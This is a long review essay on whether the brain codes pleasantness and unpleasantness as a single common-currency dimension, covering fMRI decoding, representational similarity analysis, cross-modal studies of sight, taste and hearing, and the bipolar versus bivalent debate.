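# Whether valence is a single common-currency dimension in brains

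## What it would mean for valence to be one dimension

Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. A warm bath on a cold evening has positive valence, a toothache has negative valence, and looking at a blank wall has little of either. Psychologists count valence among the basic properties of mental life. Lindquist, Satpute and colleagues point out in *The Brain Basis of Positive and Negative Affect* that every culture has a concept for it and that babies a few days old already feel pleasure and discomfort.

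How the brain represents valence is still unsettled. One old proposal is that it uses a single quantity, low for bad experiences and high for good ones. In 1897 Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, described pleasantness and unpleasantness as the two ends of one dimension. Neuroeconomists reached a similar idea by studying how brains make choices. Someone choosing between an ice cream and a magazine must compare two things that have little in common, so perhaps the brain first converts both into a "common currency". Barrett and Bliss-Moreau (2009) combined the two ideas in *Affect as a Psychological Primitive*, proposing that feelings of pleasure and displeasure supply the common metric by which people compare very different events.

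The full proposal is that one quantity applies to every sense, covers pain as well as pleasure, and also determines choices. Some of these claims could be true even if others are false.

### Valence and its neighbours

Several other properties vary along with valence, and an experiment can easily measure one of them by mistake.

The most troublesome confound is salience, meaning distance from neutral in either direction. A large win and a painful shock are both highly salient. Zhang, Fanning and colleagues (2017), in *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation*, calculated salience from pleasantness ratings on a scale of 1 to 9 by squaring each rating's distance from the midpoint. Ratings of 1 and 9 both give 16, and a rating of 5 gives zero. From the worst outcome to the best, value rises steadily, while salience falls until neutral and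 then rises. In an experiment that offers only rewards, the two rise together, so the experiment cannot distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues point out that the strongest earlier evidence for a common currency came from such experiments. Their own design added electric shocks and monetary losses to monetary gains and pleasant faces.

The review *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* describes how surprise can also separate value from salience. An unexpected reward and an unexpected punishment should move the signal in opposite directions in a region that tracks value, but in the same direction in a region that tracks salience.

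Some researchers use "salience" for whatever grabs attention, and an object can be bad without being salient in this sense. In *Salience memories formed by value, novelty and aversiveness jointly shape object responses*, monkeys learned that certain objects led to an unpleasant salty taste or to a time-out. When they could choose a neutral object instead, they avoided the salt objects 88% of the time and the time-out objects 78% of the time. But when they could look wherever they liked, they gazed at these objects no more than at neutral ones.

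Arousal is how activated or calm a person feels. It tends to rise with salience, because very good and very bad events usually stir people up, but deep contentment is calm even though it is far from neutral. Lindquist and colleagues note that researchers use "arousal" for attention, intensity of feeling and bodily activation, and that measures of these tend not to agree with one another.

Reward here means whatever an animal will work for or learn from. Lindquist and colleagues left studies of reward out of their analysis because the motivation behind reward is probably distinct from pleasure. Emotion categories divide feelings more finely than valence does. Fear, anger, disgust and sadness are all unpleasant, but a brain signal that identifies disgust may carry no information about unpleasantness in general.

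### Five claims in one phrase

"A single common-currency dimension" bundles together at least five claims:

1. One code across senses. The pattern of brain activity that marks a picture as pleasant also marks a taste or a sound as pleasant. Such a code is supramodal; a code that works for one sense only is modality-specific.
2. One line across the sign. Pleasant and unpleasant are opposite directions on the same axis, so whatever goes up with pleasantness goes down with unpleasantness.
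3. One code across kinds of experience. Pain, disgust, grief and financial loss share a code for how bad they are, and different pleasures share a code for how good they are.
4. One quantity for choice. The brain converts the options into a single number and compares the numbers.
5. One underlying process. A single mechanism produces all pleasant and unpleasant feeling.

None of these guarantees the others. Imagine a brain in which one group of cells responds to delicious tastes and beautiful pictures, and an unrelated group responds to foul tastes and ugly pictures. Its code is shared across senses, but it has no single dimension running from bad to good. The reverse can also happen. *representations of modality specific affective processing* compared pleasant and unpleasant pictures and sounds, and found brain activity sensitive to valence within each sense but not across the two. A brain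 also need not use the same arrangement throughout, since *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex* found both sense-specific and shared value signals in the frontal lobe.

A single sense can produce different kinds of experience, as the skin does with a caress and a burn. The claim that valence has a shared code across kinds of experience is therefore separate from the claim that it has one across senses. A shared code might cover sight, hearing and taste but leave out pain. Although Wundt placed feelings along a few dimensions, he thought it untenable that a toothache, an intellectual failure and a tragedy all feel bad in an identical way. A brain might also have one signal for everything bad, including pain, and a separate signal for everything good. It would then have a shared code for badness, but not a single dimension running from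 bad to good.

Research on choice often uses one name for two different ideas. On a common scale, the brain represents the values of different goods over the same range so that it can compare them, but it also keeps track of what each good is. An ice cream might score 70 and still be represented as an ice cream. A common currency drops that identity, much as the cash from a sale doesn't show what was sold. Zhang and colleagues found evidence of both in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobe. Average activity there rose with the pleasantness of the expected outcome across all four kinds of outcome, but the finer pattern of activity still differed between money and both faces and shocks. They interpret their results as strong support for a common currency. The average activity fits that interpretation, but the region as a whole still carries information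 about the kind of outcome.

A single quantity that guides choice implies little about how feelings are organized. A brain could compute one number when it makes a decision, yet have no common code for the experiences that follow. It could also feel pleasantness along a single dimension and still choose by habit.

The claim that a single process produces valence is the easiest to assume without noticing. A feeling that varies along one line from bad to good might be the difference between the outputs of two largely unrelated mechanisms. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau trace the mistake to Edward Titchener, Wundt's student, who believed that the content of a feeling reveals the process behind it. They compare it to concluding that the sun circles the earth because people see it rise and set.

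### Three hypotheses about pleasant and unpleasant feeling

Most of the scientific argument has been about the line across the sign. Lindquist and colleagues set out three positions and what each predicts.

According to the bipolar hypothesis, which goes back to Wundt, positive and negative feeling are opposite ends of one dimension in one brain system. Activity in that system should either rise steadily or fall steadily as feeling goes from unpleasant through neutral to pleasant.

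The bivalent hypothesis holds that positive and negative feeling are independent dimensions with separate brain systems. It dates from the middle of the twentieth century, when researchers noticed that people's reports of the two were often uncorrelated. If the hypothesis is right, some brain regions should respond only to pleasant events and others only to unpleasant ones. The hypothesis allows the two systems to inhibit each other often, but it requires that both can sometimes be active at once.

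The affective workspace hypothesis, the newest of the three, is that the same flexible set of brain regions produces both positive and negative feeling. A given neuron might be active in a pleasant state at one time and an unpleasant one at another, and need not be active every time the same feeling returns. If the hypothesis is right, both kinds of feeling should raise activity above neutral in the same regions, with no region reserved for either. Lindquist and colleagues tested all three hypotheses against 397 imaging studies and favoured this one.

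People's ratings of their own feelings are hard to interpret because questionnaires usually measure pleasantness and unpleasantness on separate scales, each starting from zero. If the two are perfect opposites, every pleasant moment scores zero for unpleasantness, whether it is mildly nice or ecstatic. The data then form an L instead of a straight line, so the correlation is weaker than −1. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau cite a proof that true opposites measured without error would correlate at about −0.47 on such scales. A single dimension would therefore produce a middling correlation, which can be mistaken for evidence of two.

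In *Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI*, Mattek, Burr and colleagues (2020) worked out what two models of valence predict for activity at a single point in the brain. If valence is one dimension, activity should differ most between pleasant and unpleasant events, with neutral events in between. If positivity is a separate dimension, activity at a point that tracks it should differ as much between pleasant and neutral events as between pleasant and unpleasant ones. They argue that researchers usually assume one model without testing the other, so the choice of model determines what they can find.

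A workspace that serves both good and bad feelings and a region that registers only salience would be expected to show the same average pattern, with more activity for good and bad than for neutral. Lindquist and colleagues concede that arousal might explain some of what they identify as a workspace, and Zhang and colleagues concede that some of their salience regions might be a workspace.

### What a brain scan can show

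Nearly all the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The scanner gives one reading for each small cube of brain, called a voxel, usually two to four millimetres on a side. Each reading combines the effects of activity in a very large number of neurons.

Researchers can average the responses of a region's voxels and test whether the average goes up or down, or they can keep the voxels separate and treat the region's response as a pattern, a list with one number per voxel. A decoder is a statistical model trained to predict something, such as a pleasantness rating, from that list.

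Bo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Neural representation of emotional valence in human amygdala and surrounding regions*, compared the two approaches. Twenty people looked at 60 photographs, with the pleasant and unpleasant ones matched for arousal. A decoder trained on nineteen people predicted the photographs' standard pleasantness ratings from the twentieth person's brain activity. In the core of the amygdala, an almond-shaped structure deep in the temporal lobe, predictions from the full pattern of activity correlated with the ratings at 0.164, and predictions from average activity correlated at 0.157. The difference is negligible, and both correlations are weak. Nearly 99% of the voxels there responded more to unpleasant pictures, so averaging lost almost no information. When the team included the surrounding tissue, the full pattern predicted the ratings better than the average did.

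Averaging activity across a brain region can hide a valence signal. In *Population coding of affect across stimuli, modalities and individuals*, Chikazoe, Lee and colleagues showed 128 photographs to 16 people, who rated each for positivity and for negativity. In the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the underside of the frontal lobe above the eyes, about three quarters of the valence-sensitive voxels responded to both positivity and negativity, and average activity toward the middle of the region rose with both. Based on the averages alone, this would look like a salience signal. But the pattern of activity across the same voxels put pleasant and unpleasant pictures at opposite extremes.

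Two experiences can activate the same brain region without sharing a code. If pictures and tastes both activate the orbitofrontal cortex, the region might use one code for both, or separate sets of neurons within the same voxels might respond to each.

The usual remedy is cross-decoding, in which researchers train a decoder on one kind of stimulus, such as pictures, and test it on another, such as tastes. The decoder can succeed only if something it learned from the first kind carries over to the second. In *Multivariate cross-classification*, Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015) stress that decoding can succeed within each kind and still fail across them. They describe a study of people playing rock, paper, scissors. In one region of the parietal lobe, decoders could identify both the gestures people made and the gestures they watched, but a decoder trained on one failed on the other.

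Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023) argue in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* that successful cross-decoding is evidence against a completely separate code but falls well short of showing a fully shared one, since the code could be partly shared. Cross-decoding can also mislead because each voxel pools the activity of many neurons. Suppose one set of neurons handles pleasant pictures and an entirely different set handles pleasant tastes, and both sets are spread across the voxels in the same proportions. The scanner then records identical patterns even though the two codes have no neurons in common. Soto and Narasiwodeyar demonstrated the problem in the primary visual cortex, where cross-decoding wrongly suggested that the coding of a grating's position does not depend on its tilt. Earlier work had already shown that it does. They advise also checking whether the decoder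 does worse on the new stimuli than on the kind it was trained on. A shared code is likely only if cross-decoding succeeds with no such drop.

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers measure how different the brain activity patterns are for every pair of stimuli. Chikazoe and colleagues used 128 photographs, which give 8,128 pairs. The researchers put the differences in a table, which *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* calls a representational dissimilarity matrix, and compare it with a second table of, for instance, differences in rated pleasantness. If the tables match, stimuli close in pleasantness evoke similar activity.

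*Representational geometry* explains that the method is convenient because it doesn't require working out which voxel in one brain corresponds to which in another. But two tables can match even when the patterns behind them differ. Kaplan and colleagues give the example of a banana, whose pattern may be closer to a carrot's than to a face's in both a human brain and a monkey brain, although the two brains represent the banana with different patterns. Similarly, if pictures and tastes each formed a line from bad to good, but along two unrelated directions, their separate tables would match perfectly and cross-decoding between them would fail.

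### Three codes and the test that separates them

A small example shows how much the answer depends on the choice of test. Four stimuli have pleasantness +2, +1, −1 and −2, and a region might represent them in any of three ways. Activity is measured relative to neutral, so it can be negative.

| Pleasantness | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 2 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| +1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
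| −1 | −1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| −2 | −2 | (0, 2) | 2 |

Code A is a simple example of the bipolar hypothesis, with a single axis from bad to good. Code B is an example of the bivalent hypothesis, with perpendicular axes for how good and how bad a stimulus is. Code C represents only salience.

An ordinary linear decoder trained on all four stimuli can read pleasantness directly from the axis under Code A. Under Code B, it can subtract the second number from the first to get 2, 1, −1 and −2, which is also perfect. Under Code C, +2 and −2 evoke the same activity, so the decoder's best guess is zero every time. Successful decoding therefore rules out pure salience but doesn't distinguish Code A from Code B.

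RSA does no better at telling Code A from Code B. The differences in pleasantness for the six possible pairs, smallest first, are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4. The distances under Code A are identical. Under Code B, Pythagoras' theorem gives distances of 1, 1, 1.41, 2.24, 2.24 and 2.83, which are in the same order and correlate with the pleasantness differences at 0.99. The noise in any real scan would hide the difference between that and Code A's correlation of 1. Code C gives a correlation of −0.43. Either a single line or a pair of axes would therefore produce an RSA result like the one in the OFC, in which pleasant and unpleasant lie at opposite extremes.

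Suppose we train the decoder on only the two pleasant stimuli, then use it to rank the two unpleasant ones. It learns that more activity on the first axis means more pleasant. Under Code B, the second axis had no activity during training, so the decoder gives it no weight.

| Test | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder trained on all four: predictions | 2, 1, −1, −2 | 2, 1, −1, −2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
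| RSA: correlation with pleasantness differences | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.43 |
| Trained on the pleasant pair: predictions for −1 and −2 | −1, −2 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Ranking of the unpleasant pair | correct | chance | reversed |

Under Code A, the decoder correctly ranks the mildly unpleasant stimulus above the very unpleasant one. Under Code B, it reads zero for both and ranks them at chance. Under Code C, it ranks the very unpleasant stimulus higher, because it learned only to track intensity. The test has to use ranking because a decoder that only sorted stimuli into "very pleasant" and "less pleasant" would put both unpleasant ones in the second group under Code A and appear to fail.

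Neuroscientists who study other variables already use this logic. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* calls it cross-condition generalization. The decoder is tested on whole conditions that were left out of its training, whereas ordinary decoding holds out only some trials from each condition. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* applies the method to eight stimuli that combine two colours, two shapes and two widths. It trains the decoder on some combinations, tests it on others and averages the results over 36 ways of dividing them.

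One limit of the test is the scanner's resolution. Suppose the neurons follow Code B but every voxel contains equal numbers of both types. Each voxel then sums their activity to 2, 1, 1 and 2, which is Code C. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot exclude this explanation for their salience regions. *Attentional Modulation of Brain Responses to Primary Appetitive and Aversive Stimuli*, which found few regions that told good tastes from bad ones, raises the same possibility for the striatum, a deep brain structure where recordings have found the two types of neuron close together. A reversed ranking in fMRI data may therefore mean either that the neurons register only salience or that the voxels are too big to separate the two types.

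RSA also cannot distinguish Code B from a code with one valence axis and one salience axis of equal strength. In Code B, subtracting the second number from the first gives pleasantness, and adding them gives salience. The two descriptions therefore differ only by a rotation of the axes, which doesn't change the distances RSA relies on. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau make a similar point about ratings, where the rival sets of dimensions all fit within the same circle.

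The result then depends on how strong the salience signal is. Suppose a region encodes pleasantness on one axis and salience, multiplied by a factor k, on the other. After training on the pleasant pair, the decoder's output for the mildly unpleasant stimulus exceeds its output for the very unpleasant one by an amount proportional to 1 − k². The decoder ranks the two correctly when there is no salience signal (k = 0), as in Code A. Its ranking falls to chance at k = 1, as in Code B, and reverses when k is greater than 1. A region could therefore encode valence on a single axis from bad to good and still fail the test because its salience signal is too strong.

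## Whether one brain code serves every sense

Pleasant and unpleasant things activate many of the same brain regions whichever sense detects them. The review *Emotional pictures and sounds* describes a scanning study in which emotional sights, sounds and smells all activated the OFC. A meta-analysis, *Involvement of Sensory Regions in Affective Experience*, found similar overlap in the amygdala and the anterior insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. For most senses, though, it had too few experiments to analyse pleasant and unpleasant ones separately. Overlap alone doesn't establish a shared code, so researchers have to test two senses in the same people and compare the patterns of activity directly.

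### Pictures and tastes in sixteen people

Chikazoe and colleagues tested sight and taste in the same 16 volunteers, who viewed 128 photographs and tasted small amounts of liquid in one two-hour session. The volunteers saw each photograph for three seconds and, after a five-second blank, rated how positive and how negative it was from 1 to 7. The two ratings correlated at −0.53 on average, close to what perfect opposites would give on scales of this kind.

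In each of the 100 taste trials, a tube dripped half a millilitre of liquid into the person's mouth. The liquid was sour, salty, bitter, sweet or tasteless, with 20 trials of each. Two tastes might evoke similar activity just because both are strong, so each person sampled 16 solutions beforehand, and the team chose strengths that seemed equally intense to that person. In the scanner, people swallowed, waited about eight seconds and then used the same two rating scales.

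Because 75.7% of the valence-sensitive OFC responded to both positivity and negativity, the team worked with patterns instead of averages, in four steps:

1. For every trial, they took the response of each voxel in a region and subtracted that voxel's average over all trials. The result is a list showing where activity was unusually high or low.
2. They correlated the lists for every pair of photographs and ranked the pairs by similarity.
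3. They calculated how far apart the two photographs in each pair were in valence. A photograph rated 5 for positivity and 1 for negativity scores +4, and the possible scores run from −6 to +6.
4. They used regression to predict the similarity ranks from the distances in valence. The regression also included differences in basic emotions, in visual features such as brightness and hue, and in whether the photographs showed living things.

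If valence matters, similarity should fall as distance grows, so the coefficient for valence should be negative. The team reverses its sign and calls the result the distance correspondence index. Each person has one index per region, and the t value is the group's average index divided by its standard error. The ventral temporal cortex, in the table below, is the underside of the temporal lobe and helps people recognise objects.

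| Region | Pictures | Tastes | Pictures against tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventral temporal cortex | t = 5.0 | t = 3.3 | t = 0.5 |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | t = 7.6 | t = 2.9 | t = 3.0 |

For the last column, the team correlated the pattern for every picture with the pattern for every taste (12,800 pairs). In the OFC, a picture and a taste evoked more similar patterns the closer they were in valence (P = 0.013). This was not true in the ventral temporal cortex, even though patterns there reflected the valence of both pictures and tastes. Pleasant sights and pleasant tastes seem to evoke unrelated patterns in that region.

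The OFC result is less secure than its P value suggests. The effect is probably real, but with 16 people and a t of 3.0, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.7 times the measured effect.

The team also tried to read valence in one person from other people's brain data. For each photograph, they listed its similarities to the other 127 and used everyone else's data to estimate what that list should look like for a picture of that valence. Then they checked whether the real list matched its own estimate better than the estimate for another picture. Guessing would be right half the time. In the OFC, the method was right 55.6% of the time for pictures, and 54.2% and 54.6% of the time in the two directions between pictures and tastes. A similar procedure in the ventral temporal cortex was 80.1% accurate at identifying which picture a person was looking at.

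These averages slightly understate the effect, because they include pairs of items with the same valence, which are scored at chance by design. Accuracy rose as the difference in valence between items grew. But the averages are weaker evidence of a shared code than they look, because lists of similarities can match even when the underlying patterns differ. The claim that sight and taste share a pattern therefore depends on the direct comparison in the table (t = 3.0).

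Salience, or distance from neutral, might also explain part of that result, because the team did not include it in the regression. If ratings are spread evenly from very bad to very good, differences in salience and differences in valence correlate at +0.25, because neutral items differ from extreme ones in both. OFC patterns that reflected only salience, in the same way for both senses, could therefore partly resemble a shared valence code. The correlation was negative in the earlier four-stimulus example, but that example had no neutral stimuli. Salience alone is still unlikely to explain everything the team found, because it would make the best and worst stimuli easy to confuse, whereas accuracy between pictures and tastes rose with distance in valence. The OFC may well carry both signals, as *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors* found for smells.

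### Codes that belong to one sense

The same experiment gives at least as much support to separate codes. Chikazoe and colleagues repeated the analysis within small cubes, each about a centimetre wide, across the whole brain for pictures, for tastes, and for pictures against tastes. All three analyses succeeded in the medial OFC and adjoining vmPFC, in the lateral OFC, and in the midcingulate cortex, which lies on the inner surface of each hemisphere. Only the taste analysis succeeded in the lower front part of the insula and in the posterior OFC, which are probably the first parts of the cortex to process taste. In the ventral temporal cortex, separate but neighbouring patches carried the valence of pictures and of tastes.

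Whether a cube counts as shared or separate depends partly on the thresholds. A cube counted as picture-specific if the picture result had P below 0.001 and the other two did not reach P = 0.05. A cube with a weak shared code could miss the 0.05 cut-off and be labelled as serving vision alone.

A better test compares the two senses directly in the same tissue. *Common Sense in Choice* (Shuster and Levy, 2018) did this with 26 people, who chose between a sure 10 shekels and a lottery, such as a 45% chance of 50 shekels. The amount and probability either appeared as text or were read out by a recorded voice. The researchers located each person's visual and auditory cortex with separate scans, then measured how strongly activity there rose with the value of the lottery.

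Activity in auditory cortex tracked the value of lotteries people heard, but not of those they read, both in primary auditory cortex, where sound first reaches the cortex, and in the higher areas beside it. In visual cortex, only the higher areas tracked value, and only for written lotteries. The difference between heard and written lotteries was itself significant in each of these areas, which is stronger evidence for sense-specific codes than a significant effect for one sense and a nonsignificant one for the other.

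There may even be divisions within vision. Mattek and colleagues showed people faces, complex scenes and short sentences. In the right fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the temporal lobe, the area that tracked valence lay along the upper edge of the area that responds to faces. Other areas that tracked feeling lay next to areas that responded to sentences. This layout would make sense if the brain worked out valence partly within the areas that process each kind of material, though being adjacent doesn't prove that the areas work together.

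Sense-specific codes are useful because they can show which experience has become more or less pleasant. After a large breakfast, the smell of fresh bread may lose its appeal while the sound of the coffee machine stays pleasant. If the brain represented valence only as one abstract number, that number would not show which experience had changed. Chikazoe and colleagues suggest that sense-specific codes may also let the brain give different features different weights in an overall judgement.

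### Sights and sounds

Researchers have tested sight and hearing the most, with mixed results. Svetlana Shinkareva, a psychologist at the University of South Carolina, worked on two of the experiments, which had conflicting findings. The earlier one, *Representations of modality specific affective processing*, found no valence signal common to pictures and sounds. The participants' task did not depend on how pleasant these were.

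Kim, Shinkareva and Wedell (2017), in *Representations of modality-general valence for videos and music derived from fMRI data*, then used positive, neutral and negative clips of silent video and music, controlling for arousal. This time valence did carry over from one sense to the other, but largely outside the region Chikazoe and colleagues had singled out. Activity patterns separated positive from negative clips in both senses in the precuneus (at the back of the brain's inner surface), the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain) and an area that included part of the superior temporal sulcus (a groove along the side of the temporal lobe).

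By contrast, patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex separated emotional clips from neutral ones in both senses, but did not separate good from bad. A code that marks only whether something is emotional is closer to salience than to valence, so this result fits poorly with the idea that the region represents pleasantness on an abstract scale.

The two experiments used different tasks, which could explain their disagreement. Asking people to judge their feelings may create a common pattern that is absent when they simply look and listen. This matters for the OFC result because Chikazoe and colleagues had people rate every picture and taste on the same two scales. The blood signal takes several seconds to peak, so it overlaps with the time when people were choosing their ratings. Part of the pattern shared by pleasant pictures and tastes might come from preparing to report that something was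 pleasant.

Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence against this explanation. People judged how a clip felt on some trials and what it meant on others, and the shared valence patterns held across both tasks. On the other side, *Modality-specific brain representations during automatic processing of face, voice and body expressions* found no emotion code common to faces, bodies and voices, and notes that people in earlier studies that did find one had to label the emotion. But the study looked for particular emotions, and a brain could lack a shared code for fear while having one for unpleasantness.

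Valence can be detected without asking people for ratings. *Identifying Core Affect in Individuals from fMRI Responses* decoded it in most of its 11 volunteers, who only watched video clips. The clips combined sound and picture, so the experiment couldn't show whether hearing and vision use one code.

Imagination could also produce false agreement. Someone who hears a scream may picture a terrified face, and their visual cortex may then respond much as if they had seen one. To address this, Lettieri, Handjaras and colleagues (2023) scanned people blind or deaf from birth as well as people who could see and hear (*Abstract, modality-specific and experience-dependent coding of affect in the human brain*). People born blind rely much less on visual imagery, so imagery is unlikely to explain any pattern they share with sighted viewers.

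The film was an hour-long cut of the 1996 live-action *101 Dalmatians*, presented with sound only, picture only, or both. So that people in the scanner didn't have to rate the film, the team had 62 other people report from moment to moment how pleasant it felt, on a scale from −100 to +100. A further 62 reported which of 15 emotions they were feeling. The team used both sets of reports to predict the scanned people's brain activity.

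An abstract valence code appeared in the posterior superior temporal cortex. The vmPFC also had a code that held across senses and across people with different sensory histories, but it represented categories of emotion, such as joy or fear. This fits poorly with the idea that the vmPFC reduces experience to a single number, because categories keep much of the information that a single number would lose.

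Although imagery in the missing sense can't explain the result, the plot could. The silent version had subtitles for the dialogue and the sound version had spoken descriptions, so every audience followed the same story. A brain region that tracks whether the puppies are in danger would respond alike to both versions, and its activity would rise and fall with the ratings.

However, the posterior temporal region appears in more than one study. Kim and colleagues found a shared signal near it, and so did *Stimulus arousal drives amygdalar responses to emotional expressions across sensory modalities*, which used emotional faces and voices. In that study, average activity in the region followed valence for both senses, while the amygdala followed arousal. Average activity can't establish that the senses share a pattern, and several other regions responded more strongly to the valence of faces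 than to that of voices. The posterior temporal region is also well known for processing faces, voices and other people's actions, so its role may be limited to experiences that involve other people and not extend to tastes, such as sourness.

Even within films, a general valence signal can be hard to find. Ke, Song and colleagues (2025) trained models on how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together while people watch films. Their model of arousal also worked on two other groups watching other films, but they found no such general representation of valence. This result concerns connections between regions, so local patterns of activity might still carry valence.

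*Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* (Ma and Kragel, 2026) also reports a vmPFC signal, but in a different kind of task. People followed gradual changes in emotion through morphing faces or sequences of phrases. Each sequence traced a path across a map with valence and arousal as its axes. Activity in the vmPFC rose and fell six times as the direction of travel turned through a full circle, a pattern neuroscientists associate with cells that map physical space. The same map applied to both faces and phrases. But it represents what people know about emotions, and someone can place misery on it without feeling miserable. It also has two dimensions, so the vmPFC signal in this task carries more information than a single score for pleasantness.

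### Choosing between things seen and heard

Experiments on choice report the clearest evidence of a code shared across senses, but they measure something narrower than pleasantness. Shuster and Levy estimated what each lottery was worth to each person by raising the amount to a power α and multiplying by the probability of winning. For someone with an α of 0.6, a 45% chance of 50 shekels is worth 0.45 × 50<sup>0.6</sup>, or about 4.7, and a sure 10 shekels is worth about 4.0, so that person should narrowly prefer the lottery. People's α for written lotteries correlated with their α for spoken ones at 0.97, so they treated risk in nearly the same way whether they read the lotteries or heard them.

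The researchers then trained a decoder to tell high-value lotteries from low-value ones using data from one sense, and tested it on data from the other. In the vmPFC it was right 59% of the time, where chance was 50%. This figure is an average over voxels that had already passed a significance test, which biases it upwards. A whole-brain version identified eight regions, including the amygdala and the cerebellum, with average accuracies between 58.7% and 59.2%. Such uniform results suggest that the threshold for including a voxel largely determined the reported accuracies.

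The consistency between people looks more persuasive, though the test may have been too lenient. The best cluster in the vmPFC was significant in 85% of people, when chance should produce about 5%. But the researchers estimated chance performance by shuffling the labels afresh in each of 100 rounds and averaging the results. Averaging narrows the spread of chance scores around 50%, so a score that ordinary luck could produce can look significant.

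A region that represents numbers or money would also pass the test, even if it had nothing to do with feeling, because "fifty shekels" means the same thing whether people read it or hear it. Pictures and tastes are a harder test, because a photograph of a kitten and a sip of sugar water have little in common except that people like them.

In *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, 20 volunteers learned values from experience rather than from numbers. In each round, they chose between two tones, two coloured checkerboards, or a tone and a checkerboard. The chance of a reward from each option kept shifting, so they had to rely on recent outcomes. The researchers estimated each option's current value from the recent history of rewards.

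Activity in the vmPFC rose with value for both tones and checkerboards, in overlapping places. In the left OFC, the two value signals were about two centimetres apart, with the one for tones further to the side and the one for checkerboards further back. A decoder trained on one sense and tested on the other performed better than chance in the vmPFC but not in the OFC. These results suggest that the frontal lobe holds both a value code shared across senses and codes specific to each sense. Of the models compared for how the regions influence one another, the best had signals running in both directions between each sensory cortex, its own area of the OFC and the vmPFC.

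The evidence that the OFC patches are specialised is weaker than the maps suggest. The team located the patches using the mixed choices and measured their responses in the other choices, so that they didn't test the patches on the same data that defined them. The tone patch responded to the value of tones with a strength of 0.57 and to the value of checkerboards with a strength of 0.47. The checkerboard patch showed the reverse pattern, with 0.60 for checkerboards and 0.50 for tones. This crossover was significant, but neither patch on its own responded reliably more to its preferred sense.

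The vmPFC signal may not represent value. In a control task, people followed instructions about which option to pick, so they had no values to track. The OFC signals disappeared, but a signal still appeared in the same part of the vmPFC. The researchers conclude that the vmPFC may represent the final choice, whatever the reason for it. Such a signal would be common to sight and hearing without measuring how good the options are.

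These experiments gave conflicting results for the lateral OFC. Chikazoe and colleagues found a code there that sight and taste share, whereas the foraging experiment found separate codes for sight and hearing. Shuster and Levy's whole-brain analysis makes the conflict harder to resolve, since one of its eight regions was in the left OFC, centred between the tone patch and the checkerboard patch, about a centimetre from each. Perhaps the OFC has both shared and separate codes, and experiments with 16, 20 and 26 people detected different ones. The foraging task may also have encouraged separate codes, because people had to keep a running record for each tone and each colour.

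There is more agreement on the vmPFC and the adjoining medial OFC, but neither choice experiment included anything unpleasant. The worst outcome was winning nothing or taking the sure 10 shekels, so neither experiment could separate value from salience. Of the experiments that found something common to two senses in this area, only the one with pictures and tastes has evidence of a shared pattern that separates good from bad. Kim and colleagues also used unpleasant material, but found that the medial prefrontal patterns did not separate good from bad. None of the later experiments repeated the comparison of pictures with tastes.

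### What a shared pattern means inside a voxel

Each scanner voxel in the picture and taste experiment measured 3 by 3 by 3.5 millimetres, and Chikazoe and colleagues estimate that one contains many hundreds of thousands of neurons. The centimetre-wide cube in their search held about 32 of these voxels. The analysis divided the cube into 125 smaller ones, but only by interpolating between the original measurements. A match between the pattern for a picture and the pattern for a taste therefore shows similarity only at a coarse scale.

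The maps could match even if no neuron responded to both senses, as long as the neurons for pleasant pictures tended to lie near those for pleasant tastes. Anything that reads the neurons individually would then have to learn a separate pattern for pleasantness in each sense.

Failing to find a match can be more informative, provided that each sense has a detectable pattern. If the same neurons carried valence for both senses in the ventral temporal cortex, the voxels that favoured pleasant pictures would also favour pleasant tastes. They don't appear to, so a fully shared code there is unlikely, though a partly shared one remains possible. Neurons that carry valence for both senses might be mixed so evenly through the tissue that they contribute equally to every voxel, leaving only the sense-specific neurons to form a visible pattern.

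Soto and Narasiwodeyar's advice, to check whether performance drops from one kind of stimulus to the other, is hard to apply to the OFC. The index for pictures against tastes (t = 3.0) is far below the index for pictures alone (t = 7.6), as we would expect if the code were partly shared. But it is about the same as the index for tastes alone (t = 2.9), so the shared signal might be weak only because the taste data were noisy. With five liquids and 16 people, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

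## Whether pleasant and unpleasant lie on one line

A brain could use one code for pleasant pictures and pleasant tastes without encoding unpleasantness as the opposite of pleasantness. Psychologists argued for decades over whether the two are opposites, and for most of that time their only evidence was people's reports of their own feelings.

### What questionnaires can settle

People's ratings of pleasant and unpleasant moods correlate weakly. Bradburn in 1969 and Costa and McCrae in 1980 concluded from this that pleasantness and unpleasantness are separate dimensions. This view, called the bivalent hypothesis, had become dominant by the 1990s.

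Russell and Carroll (1999), in *On the bipolarity of positive and negative affect*, argued that researchers were wrong to expect the same correlation between opposite feelings in every study, because the correlation depends on the period people are asked about, the answer scale and the choice of words. Someone looking back over a month can truthfully report a lot of happiness and a lot of sadness without ever having felt both at once. Random errors in people's answers also weaken correlations, which makes opposites look more independent than they are.

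A subtler problem is that answer scales can make people who feel nothing in particular appear to feel a fair amount of both happiness and sadness. *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?* (Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo, 2001) describes how Carroll and Russell gave people a seven-point scale from "not happy" to "happy" and asked them to label the five points in between. Everyone gave the lowest of these a negative label such as "sad", and most people put neutral near the middle. On scales like this, a person who feels neutral may pick the midpoint for both happiness and sadness. Carroll and Russell instead asked first whether people felt happy at all, and asked how happy only if they said yes. With questions in this form, only 11% of people said they were both happy and sad.

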